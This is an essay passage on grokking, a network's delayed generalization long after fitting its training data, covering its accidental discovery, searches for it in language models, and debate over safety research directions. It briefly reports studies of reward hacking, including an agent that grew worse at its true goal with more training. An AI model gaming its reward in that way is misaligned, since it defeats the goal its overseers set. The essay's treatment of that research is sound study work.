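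In the discussion under *future ML systems will be qualitatively different* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for abrupt change had come from Engineering. The reader wrote that it showed at most that such changes are hard to predict, not that philosophers would predict them any better. Steinhardt didn't dispute where the evidence had come from. He replied that he didn't consider Engineering inferior and that each approach had its own strengths. He thought the default in machine learning was about 95% empirical evidence and 5% philosophy, and he wanted something closer to an even split. He put himself at 70 to 30 in favor of data.

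The reader was nearly right on that point. People trying to build capable systems or understand how networks learn found GPT-3's new abilities, AlphaZero's chess concepts and grokking. The reward hacking study is an exception because concern about safety prompted it, but its methods were just as experimental. Worry about sudden change gave people a reason to care about grokking once it was known, but nothing in the essay suggests that this worry would have led anyone to discover it.

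The same discussion suggests that somebody could also have arrived at grokking by predicting it. Steinhardt wrote that he would like to see a model that explained the effect, and a reader sketched one in which a mild penalty on complexity slowly moves an overfitted network toward a simple solution that generalizes. Liu and colleagues and Varma and colleagues later worked out accounts much like this one, but every part of the reader's explanation was familiar before 2021.

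Nobody seems to have predicted grokking before its discovery, and Steinhardt's first response helps to show why. He expected longer training to lead to a more complex solution, which is the ordinary view and the usual justification for early stopping. A researcher with the reader's idea would have had to trust it over that view long enough to keep a failed run going.

### What researchers watch now

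The safety argument for studying training has become more explicit since 2022. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that if a little more training can produce a new ability, tests of a half-trained model give only limited assurance about the finished one. It adds that a model's behavior and its internal mechanisms may change at different times, so researchers need to track both.

Much of the current work follows language models as they learn from ordinary text. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) examined 19 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights. Two measures of how the model's internal signals behave across its layers jumped together between steps 256 and 512. The paper compares this jump with grokking and with the formation of induction heads. The measurements can't show how sharp the change was, because training doubled between those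 two checkpoints.

*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied the order in which models saw their training text, for example by starting with common words or words that children learn early, and used a statistical method to divide each training run into phases. Models went through the same phases under every ordering but spent different amounts of time in each, so the order of the text seems to have affected the timing of development more than its course.

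Other researchers build a task they can fully control. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) uses data from an artificial language whose statistics the researchers can calculate exactly. The transformer first used pairs and triples of neighboring symbols, with only its first layers active, and gradually came to represent the deeper structure of a sentence in its middle layers. Such a language would suit an experiment with limited data, but the researchers wanted to find out which patterns a network learns first.

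*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long work on the theory of deep learning, sets out a method for this kind of research. The researcher identifies a visible event, tracks hidden quantities such as attention patterns, builds a simplified model of how they change, and tests the model by intervening in training. Grokking is one of its standard examples. Like the progress measures for modular addition, the method would not have helped a team that had never seen a network grok, because it starts with an event that someone has already seen.

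### A route without the accident

The most plausible route to grokking starts from parity. Benjamin Edelman, Surbhi Goel, Sham Kakade and Cyril Zhang, who all worked on the 2022 parity paper, had come close to finding grokking in October 2021 with *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*. They trained transformers on two kinds of puzzle with hidden bits. In one, the answer was 1 only if three particular bits were all 1. They trained the network for this puzzle on a fixed set of examples and tested it on others. With strings of 400 bits, a network trained on 100 examples overfitted, and one trained on 200 found the rule.

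For the other puzzle, parity, they used fresh examples at every step and saw the loss drop abruptly from the level of guessing to almost nothing. If they had used a fixed sample for parity too, they would have had most of what grokking requires. They said they didn't because parity needs so few examples and so many steps that they found it difficult to design an informative experiment on sample size. The paper came out five months after the workshop, so it isn't clean evidence of what people would have done without knowing about grokking, but neither experiment depended on that knowledge.

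From there, a discovery without the forgotten run would have needed about five steps.

1. **Someone sees an abrupt jump on a task with an exact rule.** The four authors had done this by October 2021.
2. **They switch to a fixed sample.** They might do so to find out whether the jump depends on the number of steps or the number of examples. This step could easily fail, because fresh random bits cost nothing and rule out overfitting, which most researchers regard as a nuisance.
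3. **They try a range of sample sizes, with weight decay.** Only some sizes show the delay, but researchers routinely run sweeps of this kind, and a reasonably broad one would include a few that work.
4. **They keep training after the network has fitted the sample.** This is what the accident did for OpenAI.
5. **They recognize the late improvement as a finding in its own right.**

The fourth step would have been easier for a parity researcher than for Burda and Edwards. Someone who has watched networks score at chance for thousands of steps and then solve the puzzle has a reason to be patient with a flat curve. They would also want to compare runs fairly, and the simplest way is to give every run the same number of steps, whatever its training accuracy. A limit long enough for the slowest runs on fresh data might well have been long enough for some of the fixed samples. But unlike a network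 on the fresh-data plateau, a network with no remaining training errors looks finished, and a team that stopped each run at that point to save time would have recorded the small samples as ordinary overfitting.

The last step is easy to underrate. The 2022 parity paper gives grokking one paragraph of the main text and a short appendix, even though grokking already had a name and a famous example by then. The 2021 paper describes the parity jump itself as a curious finding and leaves it for later. Without the OpenAI result, late generalization could have been published as an oddity of parity problems, and other researchers might have taken years to look for it elsewhere.

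To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a team that has reached the first step has an even chance each of switching to a fixed sample, training for long enough and seeing that the result matters, and that the third step always succeeds. One team in eight would then make the discovery, and ten independent teams would have about a 74% chance of at least one success. Real teams are not independent, because they learn from the same textbooks and copy each other's code. A habit that misleads one team, such as always generating fresh data, probably misleads most of the others. The true chance for ten teams would therefore be lower than 74%, though still well above the chance for a single team.

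Researchers studying sudden jumps as a threat could have started at the second step of this route if they had wanted a small, fully controlled example of a sudden change. Olsson and colleagues hoped that studying one such change closely would yield lessons for safety. But they already had an example in real language models that didn't require memorization, a fixed sample or extra training time. They therefore had less need for a toy problem than the parity researchers, who had no other way to study their question.

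## Does grokking tell us anything about sudden jumps in large models?

Plots of grokking and of emergent abilities both show a measured ability changing abruptly while some input to training changes gradually. That input was the number of training steps in the division run and the size of the model in GPT-3's arithmetic. The similar curves may have different causes, though, and the two cases differ in at least three ways.

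One difference is that grokking is a jump over training time, while the sudden jumps in large models appear as model size increases. In Song and Ye's experiments on modular division, the smallest networks failed even on their training examples within the time allowed, and the next sizes up generalized without a consistent delay. The jump from failure to success as size increased therefore occurred among networks that did not reliably grok.

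The network in the division run also trained on its equations roughly 100,000 times, whereas a large language model trains on most of its text about once. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that grokking could become more relevant because developers are running out of high-quality human text, and much longer training on the same text might still produce generalization. This is a conjecture, not an experimental result. The paper also lists synthetic data among the other ways around the shortage, which would supply new text instead of repeating the old.

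Finally, a division table has one rule, so a network that learns it can fill in nearly all the missing answers. A language model learns many skills at different times, and each could appear abruptly while the average score rose smoothly. Anyone looking for grokking in a language model therefore has to examine one skill, or one kind of text, at a time.

### Looking for grokking during pretraining

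Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, did this with OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights whose developers had published its checkpoints. They used ten evenly spaced checkpoints from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each of four subjects (math, code, common sense and chemistry), they used 10,000 samples of the training text and 10,000 test samples.

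They had to redefine grokking because the model was not training on the test tasks and had no validation set for them. They counted a piece of training text as memorized once the model's loss on it fell below a threshold and stayed within 0.05 of its final value. Grokking then meant that scores on related test questions began to rise sharply long after that point. Before each test, they briefly trained the checkpoint to follow instructions.

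Li and colleagues state that grokking in the original sense, in which a model memorizes most of its data at around the same time and later improves on most test questions together, doesn't occur in language model pretraining. They report what they call local grokking. They grouped the training text by when the model memorized it and the test questions by when the model began to get them consistently right, then paired groups with similar content. In the math pairs they show, test accuracy rose sharply after the loss on the matching text had levelled off, and the delay was longer for text that the model memorized later.

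"Memorized" has a looser meaning here than in the division run, where the network got almost every training equation right. In Li and colleagues' checks on the chemistry text, the loss threshold for memorization was between 1.5 and 2.0. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss in that range means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 14 to 22%. A text could also count as memorized before the model had trained on it at all. They acknowledge this and say that earlier work might have called it generalization.

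Their grouping can also create a jump even when the model improves steadily. Suppose a model permanently masters ten more questions out of 100 at each of ten checkpoints. Its overall score rises in a straight line, but if we sort the questions by the checkpoint at which it mastered them, every group shows a sudden jump. The remaining evidence is the delay, which depends on how texts were paired with questions. Similar content doesn't show that a text taught the model to answer the question paired with it. The checkpoints were also about 120,000 training steps apart, too far to show how sudden any change was.

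OLMoE is a mixture of experts, so each layer sends its input through a few of many specialized sub-networks. The more interesting result is that after the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the paths those texts took through the experts became more alike. Pairs of a math text and a code text showed no such trend, so the change was not a uniform drift. It resembles the gradual internal change that Nanda and colleagues found in modular addition. The less the paths differed, the higher the test accuracy was, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98 across the four subjects.

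However, these correlations rest on very few points, because Li and colleagues used only the checkpoints after accuracy began its sustained rise. Several of their rank correlations are 0.9487 in size, which is what four points with one tie would give. In chemistry, training loss had a rank correlation with accuracy of the same size, but in the wrong direction, with higher accuracy when the loss was higher. With so few checkpoints, almost any quantity that drifts steadily during training will seem to predict the scores.

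Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, that the extra training before each test makes it unclear whether pretraining alone produced the changes. Their other criticism is that Li and colleagues had no validation split and so defined memorization by training loss alone.

Muckatira and colleagues built a substitute for the missing split. They trained models with 35 to 130 million weights on web text for 2,000 steps and tested them on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model was right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. They then sorted the pairs by whether the decisive phrase ("this sketch" or "this sketches") appeared word for word in the training text.

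In five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on the first group earlier, usually by 100 to 900 steps. Random splits of the same sizes rarely gave such long lags. The difference in probability between the two sentences generally rose over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement probably did not come from all-or-nothing scoring, which Schaeffer and colleagues blamed for many emergent abilities.

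This is better evidence of a delay, but the delay is modest. Muckatira and colleagues started with 67 sets of sentence pairs and set aside 46 because the model learned them almost at once or never reached 80%. Further filters left six, and one of those showed no lag. The random splits also can't rule out a simpler explanation. Phrases that occur in web text probably contain more common words, and a model may learn the grammar of common words first. In any case, a lag of a few hundred steps while the model is still improving is very different from the division run, and nobody would have mistaken it for failure and stopped training.

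### Combining two facts

Grokking does occur outside arithmetic when the training data are small enough to repeat. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) taught an eight-layer transformer 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, along with some of the conclusions that follow from combining two facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" imply that Barack's wife was born in 1964. The network had to give such conclusions without writing out the intermediate step.

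The training data contained 7.2 conclusions for every fact the network could combine. After about 14,000 steps, the network got over 99% of its training examples right, but its best score on new conclusions up to then was 9.2%. That score came close to 100% after about 50 times as much training. At the batch size used, fitting the training data took roughly 23 passes through it, and generalizing took more than 1,100.

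The delay depended on the ratio of conclusions to facts. With 18 conclusions per fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new conclusions before it finished fitting its training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no real difference. Wang and colleagues concluded that the mix of data matters more than the amount, which corrects the idea of a critical dataset size.

They also found that, even after 2 million training steps, the network could not combine facts that had appeared in training only on their own, never as part of a conclusion. It looked up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, but nothing in training had led it to store a second copy of those facts higher up. On a different task, comparing two entities (which of two people is older, for instance), the network looked up both facts in the same layers and succeeded even with facts that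 had appeared only on their own, again after a long delay.

Later work has confirmed the delay and narrowed the conclusions it supports. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same progression from memorizing to generalizing, then a slower stage in which the network learned to use an isolated fact as the first step of a conclusion, but never as the second. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) finds that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

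In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) looked for grokking in networks trained on real facts from Wikipedia. Their original data had only about one conclusion for every two facts. A network trained on the original comparison questions fitted them perfectly but showed no late improvement. They then used a language model to expand the data from 120 facts to 1,000 and from 60 comparison questions to 8,000. Accuracy on new comparisons that used isolated facts rose from 59% to 96%. For conclusions that chain facts together, a similar expansion raised accuracy only from 3% to 7%. The paper's headline accuracy of 95 to 100% therefore applies to comparisons, the easier task, and most of the data behind it are synthetic.

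Waiting for a network to grok may not be worthwhile. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one network extra examples that used each isolated fact as both the first and the second step. It learned to answer within 300,000 training steps, while an ordinary grokking run took about a million, and both networks used the same internal mechanism. Neither could reliably use newly learned facts as the second step. Another network produced a typical grokking curve without ever looking up the intermediate fact, so the curve alone doesn't show which mechanism a network has learned. These networks reuse the same weights from layer to layer, so the results may not hold for ordinary transformers.

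These experiments suggest that large models can learn an ability late when examples of it are sparse, and sooner when the examples are richer. A developer who noticed that a model was weak at a task would have good reason to add data before trying a training run 50 times as long.

### Robustness that arrives late

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, looked for a delay in a different measure, accuracy on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network give the wrong answer. They trained ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, and kept testing it on adversarial versions of the test images. Accuracy on these began to rise after about 10,000 training steps. By 200,000 steps it was almost as high as accuracy on the ordinary images, which had levelled off much earlier.

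Humayun and colleagues called this delayed robustness and found it with ordinary starting weights, in several image classifiers and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. In their explanation, a network of this type divides the space of possible inputs into regions and applies a linear formula within each. Late in training, the boundaries between regions move away from the training examples and gather where the network switches from one answer to another, so a small change to an input has less effect. They could not say why the boundaries move so late.

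The title overstates the findings. The networks did well on ordinary test images without the long delay, so in most of these experiments they had already generalized in the usual sense. The main experiments also left out batch normalization, a widely used component that rescales signals within the network. When the team added it, the effect disappeared or came much later.

Other researchers have followed up on the finding. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) tries to connect the density of regions to robustness mathematically, and *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shows delayed robustness again in a network trained on handwritten digits. Like the late improvement in grammar that Murty and colleagues saw, delayed robustness means that a network can keep changing in important ways after its usual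 test score has levelled off.

### Is grokking an edge case?

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that grokking doesn't matter much in practice. They class it as an edge case, a result that challenges researchers' intuitions but doesn't appear prominently in real applications. It occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the data grow. Citing Dziri and colleagues, they write that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. Li and colleagues' study has not really overturned this, since it also found no grokking in the original sense.

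Two of their other points need more qualification. They say that grokking on other kinds of data, such as images, depends on greatly enlarged starting weights. This fairly describes the *Omnigrok* experiments, but the small arithmetic networks grokked without enlarged weights, and Wang and colleagues used a standard transformer. They also note that grokking looks much less dramatic when loss is plotted instead of accuracy. The choice of measure can change how sharp a rise looks, but it can't remove the delay in the division run, where the loss on new examples also took until about step 100,000 to start recovering.

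Research on grokking can be useful even if large models don't grok. Jeffares and van der Schaar object to explanations that fit one odd result and nothing else, but they think odd results such as grokking are useful for testing broad theories of how networks learn. One contrived counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that a network whose validation loss keeps rising has nothing more to learn. Work on grokking also led Prieto and colleagues to find a numerical weakness in softmax, the standard function for turning a network's scores into probabilities, and to propose a more stable replacement.

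Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything networks now do, and that working out how a network solves it may not reveal the general principles of generalization. Even for modular arithmetic, a team at MIT could identify the algorithm in only about 40% of the networks it trained, although the later experiments in *Grokking Can Be Steered* produced the same algorithm each time.

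### Why real jumps can have different causes

In his essay *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Boaz Barak asks whether sudden jumps are fundamental, a mirage or both, and his answer is close to "both". Better measures often reveal steady progress under an abrupt curve, as they did for parity and modular addition, but the jump in what a model can get done may still be real. He also gives an early example from OpenAI's first GPT model, whose developers noticed in 2018 that at some point during training it became much better at telling positive sentences from negative ones.

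His main argument concerns tasks with many steps, where one mistake spoils the result. It explains a lot about long chains of reasoning but very little about modular division, where the answer is a single symbol. Hidden progress can also have different causes. In grokking, a network has to lose its memorized answers before its score rises, but a network learning parity from fresh data has no memorized answers to lose. Hidden progress in a large model would therefore not be enough to show that the model had grokked.

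### Existence, explanation and forecasting

People who say that grokking is relevant to large models could mean that it proves abrupt gains are possible, that it explains the gains seen in large models, or that it helps forecast them.

Grokking proves that a neural network can go from near-chance to near-perfect generalization long after it has fitted its training data, and in some runs the rise is sharp. But researchers no longer need it to show that sudden gains occur in language models. Olsson and colleagues found one when induction heads formed, and Baherwani and colleagues found others in the Pythia models. Grokking adds a clear case in which a network still learned a great deal after its training score was perfect and its test score had stayed flat.

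Little evidence supports grokking as the explanation for sudden jumps in large models. A model would have to store the answers to particular examples, fail on similar new ones, and later replace the stored answers with a more general method. OpenAI found fewer than 1% of its three-digit addition problems in GPT-3's training text, so there is no sign that GPT-3 learned addition this way. Li and colleagues and Muckatira and colleagues found delays but did not show that a general method had replaced stored answers. Combining facts is a more plausible candidate, because Wang and colleagues saw signs of such a replacement in their small network. To make the case for a large model, researchers would need to find a skill that appears suddenly, show that the model was already answering the training examples of that skill correctly, and then change how often those examples repeat to see whether the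 delay changes.

Forecasting has worked only in a narrow setting. Song and Ye used their results for moduli up to 139 to fit formulas for how fast networks memorize and generalize. The formulas predicted that no network size would grok consistently for moduli above about 168, and this held for the sizes they tested at 197 and 199, outside the fitted range. But they knew the task in advance and trained ten networks for every combination of size and modulus. They also predicted only whether generalization would lag behind memorization, not when an unfamiliar ability would appear.

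Developers of large models face a much harder problem. The progress measures for modular addition require knowing the finished algorithm, and Li and colleagues tested their routing measure on only one model. Barak points out that even with an exact forecast of the next model's loss, developers may not know which new tasks the model will be able to do.

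## What would a later discovery have cost?

If the coworker had remembered to stop the run, the harm from a later discovery would have depended on how long someone else took to find grokking and on what other researchers actually did with the result during that time. A ten-year delay would do no harm if nobody used the discovery, but a six-month delay could matter a great deal if an important safety test relied on it.

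### Estimating the wait

Let r be the number of suitable experiments that people run each year. A suitable experiment trains on a small, fixed set of examples, with workable settings, for long enough that the network generalizes late. Let q be the probability that the people running one of them notice the late improvement and pursue it. On average they make rq discoveries a year. If the experiments are independent and the rate stays constant, the expected wait for the first discovery is 1/(rq) years, and the chance that nobody has made it after t years is

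exp(−rqt)

| r | q | Average wait | No discovery after one year | No discovery after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 2 years | 61% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.5 | About ten weeks | 0.7% | Less than one in a million |

These inputs are only illustrations, but the years before the accident provide a rough check on them. The transformer and AdamW both date from 2017, so the OpenAI team's main tools had been available for about three and a half years by early 2021. With r = 10 and q = 0.5, the chance that nobody would have found grokking in that time is about one in 40 million, so those inputs are far too high for that period. With r = 2 and q = 0.25, the chance is about 17%, so the wait doesn't rule those inputs out. But one discovery is very little data, and a standard 90% interval for the average wait runs from about 14 months to almost 70 years.

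The evidence on r is mixed. The experiments take little compute, but most earlier work on algorithmic tasks used unlimited data. Power and colleagues mention some studies that varied the number of training examples, including one by Reed and de Freitas in 2015, but these mostly compared network designs. The rate was probably rising by 2021, as GPT-3 had drawn attention to arithmetic and other groups were starting to train small transformers on puzzles. If r starts at 2 and doubles every year, with q still at 0.25, the chance of no discovery after three years falls from 22% to under 1%.

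The best evidence about q is what people did when they saw something similar. Karpathy turned his winter-break surprise into a practical tip. Csordás and colleagues presented their late gains as a matter of better tuning, and the 2021 parity paper left its sudden jump for later work. None of these researchers had seen the whole pattern, which would have been harder to ignore, but their reactions suggest that q could easily have been below one half.

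The model's average wait can also mislead if the teams share a bad habit. Suppose rq is equally likely to be 5 a year or, because almost everyone stops training too early, 0.05 a year. The average wait is then about ten years, but there is an even chance that somebody finds grokking within eight months. Most of the average comes from the case where almost everyone stops too early.

A wait of several decades still seems unlikely, because AI systems can now run experiments like these. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to propose machine learning experiments, run them and write up the results. It produced hundreds of papers in a week. One paper proposed tracking a network's complexity while it groks, and months later a human researcher independently published essentially the same idea in more depth. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Anthropic's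 Claude wrote and ran the experiment code under the author's direction.

Both systems worked on a phenomenon that people had already named, so neither case shows that an AI system would have discovered it, but both show how r could grow. With 500 suitable experiments a year, the average wait would be about ten weeks even if q were only 0.01. However, an automated researcher that has learned from human code may also have learned when humans usually stop training.

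### What researchers built on grokking

Grokking attracted a lot of research. As of June 2025, Jeffares and van der Schaar counted 7,272 citations to the papers that introduced grokking, double descent and the lottery ticket hypothesis (the idea that a large network contains a small one that would do as well if trained alone). Three leading conferences in 2024 accepted 389 papers that used at least one of the three names. Grokking accounts for only part of these totals, and a paper that mentions it doesn't necessarily depend on it.

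The best-known work to come out of the discovery of grokking is the analysis of modular addition by Neel Nanda and colleagues, which explained a network unusually well. According to Quanta Magazine, Nanda became interested in the OpenAI paper because it didn't explain what the network had learned. His team found a cosine formula that accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's raw scores for the possible answers. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the test loss fell by about 80%.

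Only the three-phase account of training in that analysis required a delay. When Nanda and colleagues trained on enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, and their account of the algorithm was broadly the same for the different shares of the table they trained on. Their methods came from earlier research on circuits, and they credit the idea of a progress measure to Barak and colleagues, who had developed it for parity.

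Later work on the algorithm also relied more on modular addition than on grokking. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that networks much like Nanda's often add by a "pizza" method instead of his "clock" method. The pizza method can be pictured as two arrows from the center of a clock face to the numbers being added, with a line through the center halfway between them. For 3 and 5, the line passes through 4 and 10, as it does for 2 and 6, and for 9 and 11. All three pairs add up to 8 modulo 12, so the line identifies the answer. As the researchers changed a network's width or the strength of its attention, it switched sharply between the two methods.

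*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one more general method, similar to the Chinese remainder theorem, by which you can identify a number from 0 to 14 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups single out one. For example, in a pizza network for addition modulo 59, a neuron that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it.

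A team could have done all of this with a network that generalized promptly, but grokking gave researchers a reason to study modular addition. Without it, researchers who wanted a small network to take apart could have chosen copying, reversing or sorting, which were already standard tasks. They would probably have developed similar methods, though the result might have been less striking than finding a network that had learned to use trigonometry.

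Theories of the delay in grokking, however, could not exist without the discovery of grokking. Truong and colleagues wrote in 2026 that earlier work had mostly documented grokking or examined what the networks learned, without offering a quantitative theory of how long it takes. In October 2026, Gning and Dohmatob were still asking what determines the delay. Song and Ye also cite a method that speeds up grokking by amplifying the slowly changing part of the training signal, which is useful only if there is a delay to shorten.

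Some of this work applies to any network. Gning and Dohmatob, for example, point out that fitting the training data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events, and that the gaps between them can have different causes even when the curves look similar. A researcher could have learned much the same lesson from the hidden progress of networks learning parity, though the team that explained that progress already knew about grokking.

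Discovering grokking a year or two later would therefore have delayed research on delayed generalization by about as long, and interpretability research by less. In early 2022, people who worry about sudden changes would also have lacked one of their clearest examples. Nothing in this record suggests that a practical safety measure would have failed without the earlier discovery.

### Placing the accident

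Yaqub (2018), in *Serendipity*, sorts lucky discoveries into four types by whether the researchers were pursuing a particular problem and what the discovery solved. He began with 118 examples from Merton's archives and named the types after people who had written about such discoveries.

| Type | Were they pursuing a particular problem? | What did the discovery solve? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
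| Mertonian | Yes | That problem, by an unexpected route | Goodyear's heat-resistant rubber |
| Walpolian | Yes | A different problem | Viagra, which Pfizer was developing for angina |
| Bushian | No | A problem that already existed | Saccharin, from general research on sugar |
| Stephanian | No | A problem that nobody had posed yet | Ørsted's moving compass needle, later important for the telegraph |

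If MIT Technology Review is right about what Burda and Edwards wanted to know, they were working on a particular problem and solved it by an unexpected route, the forgotten run, which makes the run Mertonian. But the discovery that became famous was the long gap between memorizing and generalizing, and they hadn't set out to study that, so grokking is Walpolian as a discovery about training.

Yaqub warns that the type of serendipity can depend on how much of the story one includes. Goodyear had spent ten years on the problem before his accident with a hot stove, but without that history the accident looks like aimless luck. Power and colleagues present their paper as a general study of how networks generalize, so a reader who knew only the paper might call the research untargeted and the discovery Stephanian. The two accounts of the forgotten run make that reading less convincing.

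Yaqub also describes how such discoveries happen, including through errors, observant people and contact between researchers. One of his examples closely resembles the forgotten run. Barry Marshall was trying to grow bacteria from patients with stomach inflammation. His laboratory assumed that the bacteria would grow within two days, so it threw out any plate that showed nothing after 48 hours. Months of attempts failed. Then the laboratory accidentally left the plates in the incubator for five days over an Easter weekend, and Marshall returned to find bacteria growing. The 48-hour limit was an early-stopping rule, and it was sensible given the laboratory's assumption.

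The biologist Max Delbrück called a useful degree of carelessness "limited sloppiness". His colleague Salvador Luria added that the experimenter must be able to trace a surprise back to the careless step. The forgotten training run met that condition unusually well because, as far as anyone has said, only its length was unplanned, so the team knew what to repeat.

### Should research start from a threat?

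One view is that undirected research finds things that no threat model (an account of how an AI system might cause harm) covers. Vikrant Varma, who led the work on circuit efficiency, made a similar case in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He gave two reasons a safety researcher in 2021 could have cared about grokking. The first was that it looked like a network that behaves normally and then suddenly generalizes in a very different way, though he called that resemblance superficial. The second was that grokking was confusing, and understanding it might reveal what kinds of programs training tends to produce.

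Varma thought companies had too little incentive to do such work, since it is riskier and harder to justify than lowering a large model's loss. He also saw it as one of several uncorrelated bets on making AI safer. Filan raised the worry that the same insights could make AI more powerful. Varma was unsure, but expected developers to make most of that progress anyway. If so, a later discovery of grokking would have slowed them only a little.

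The opposing view is that researchers should start from a feared failure, and that they will find important phenomena by the time those phenomena matter. Jeffares and van der Schaar share the concern about usefulness, though they don't argue from feared failures. They want researchers to ask beforehand whether a theory will apply in other settings.

Grokking fits the claim about undirected work in one respect, because apparently nobody had predicted it, as a threat or otherwise. But Burda and Edwards were pursuing a specific question, though one unrelated to any threat. Their success is a stronger argument for asking many kinds of questions than for research with no particular aim. Yaqub makes the similar point about science policy that lucky discoveries also come out of targeted projects, so their existence doesn't by itself favor untargeted ones. Finding something that no threat model includes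 is valuable for safety only if it turns out to matter, which remains doubtful for grokking in large models.

Directed research did reasonably well by its own standards. Within a year of the workshop, Pan and colleagues had reported sharp increases in reward hacking, and Olsson and colleagues had traced an abrupt change in real language models. Both results were closer to what those researchers feared than grokking was. Grokking is a surprising improvement, such as a network suddenly learning to divide, so missing it would not count heavily against a program designed to find harmful failures.

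A surprising change for the worse would be a fairer test. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports one, called anti-grokking. After about ten million steps without weight decay, ten times as many as in the published division run, networks lost their ability to generalize. Unlike ungrokking, this happened without switching to a smaller training set. Research into a harmless improvement had led to a deterioration that nobody was looking for. But Pan and colleagues, who started from a threat, had already found an Atari agent that got worse at its true goal with more training.

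When finding a late change is urgent, a team that knows what it is looking for can run many suitable experiments and watch for the right sign. This raises both r and q, so a wait of ten weeks becomes plausible. Urgency helps much less if the team has no idea that late changes are possible, and an average wait of two years would be far too long if a developer were about to release a model. This is a good reason to keep some research going that no current threat model calls for, though we can't tell from one accident how much.

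### The runs that found nothing

One accident is also a biased sample. People presumably forget to stop training runs fairly often, and if the model is still failing when they return, they delete the run without reporting it. If 1,000 forgotten runs produced two good stories and nobody recorded the other 998, the public evidence would look the same as it does now. Karpathy's anecdote and Power's show that a forgotten run can lead to a discovery, but they are almost no evidence of how often this happens.

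Yaqub's collection has the same limitation. He lists several discoveries that followed a vacation, including Fleming's penicillin, but he collected only discoveries, so the list leaves out vacations that no discovery followed. Some successes are missing too. A student named Scott reported that a secretion from the pancreas controls how the body uses sugar, but his supervisor dismissed the observation and edited the article before publication. Scientists may also leave luck out of their papers because it makes them look less competent, or because journals favor tidy arguments. The OpenAI paper doesn't mention a forgotten run.

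These gaps distort the model in opposite directions. Missing records of failures make long runs look more productive than they are. A team may also have run a suitable experiment and ignored the result, and omitting these near-discoveries makes r look too low and q too high.

Leaving runs on also uses computing time that could go to other experiments, which is easy to miss in the success stories. A one-hour run that continues for a week uses as much computing time as 168 one-hour runs, some of which might also have found something. Yaqub worries that pressure for efficiency suppresses discoveries that come from errors, and early stopping is that kind of efficiency. But without the failure rate for extended runs, nobody can tell whether the computing time saved by stopping early is worth the discoveries lost.

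A laboratory could measure how often its failed runs would have succeeded with more training. It would register its plan in advance, as Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend for this field, then pick failed runs at random, extend all of them by a fixed factor and report every result. If none of 300 extended runs succeeded, the laboratory could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a hundred of its failed runs would have succeeded with that much more training.
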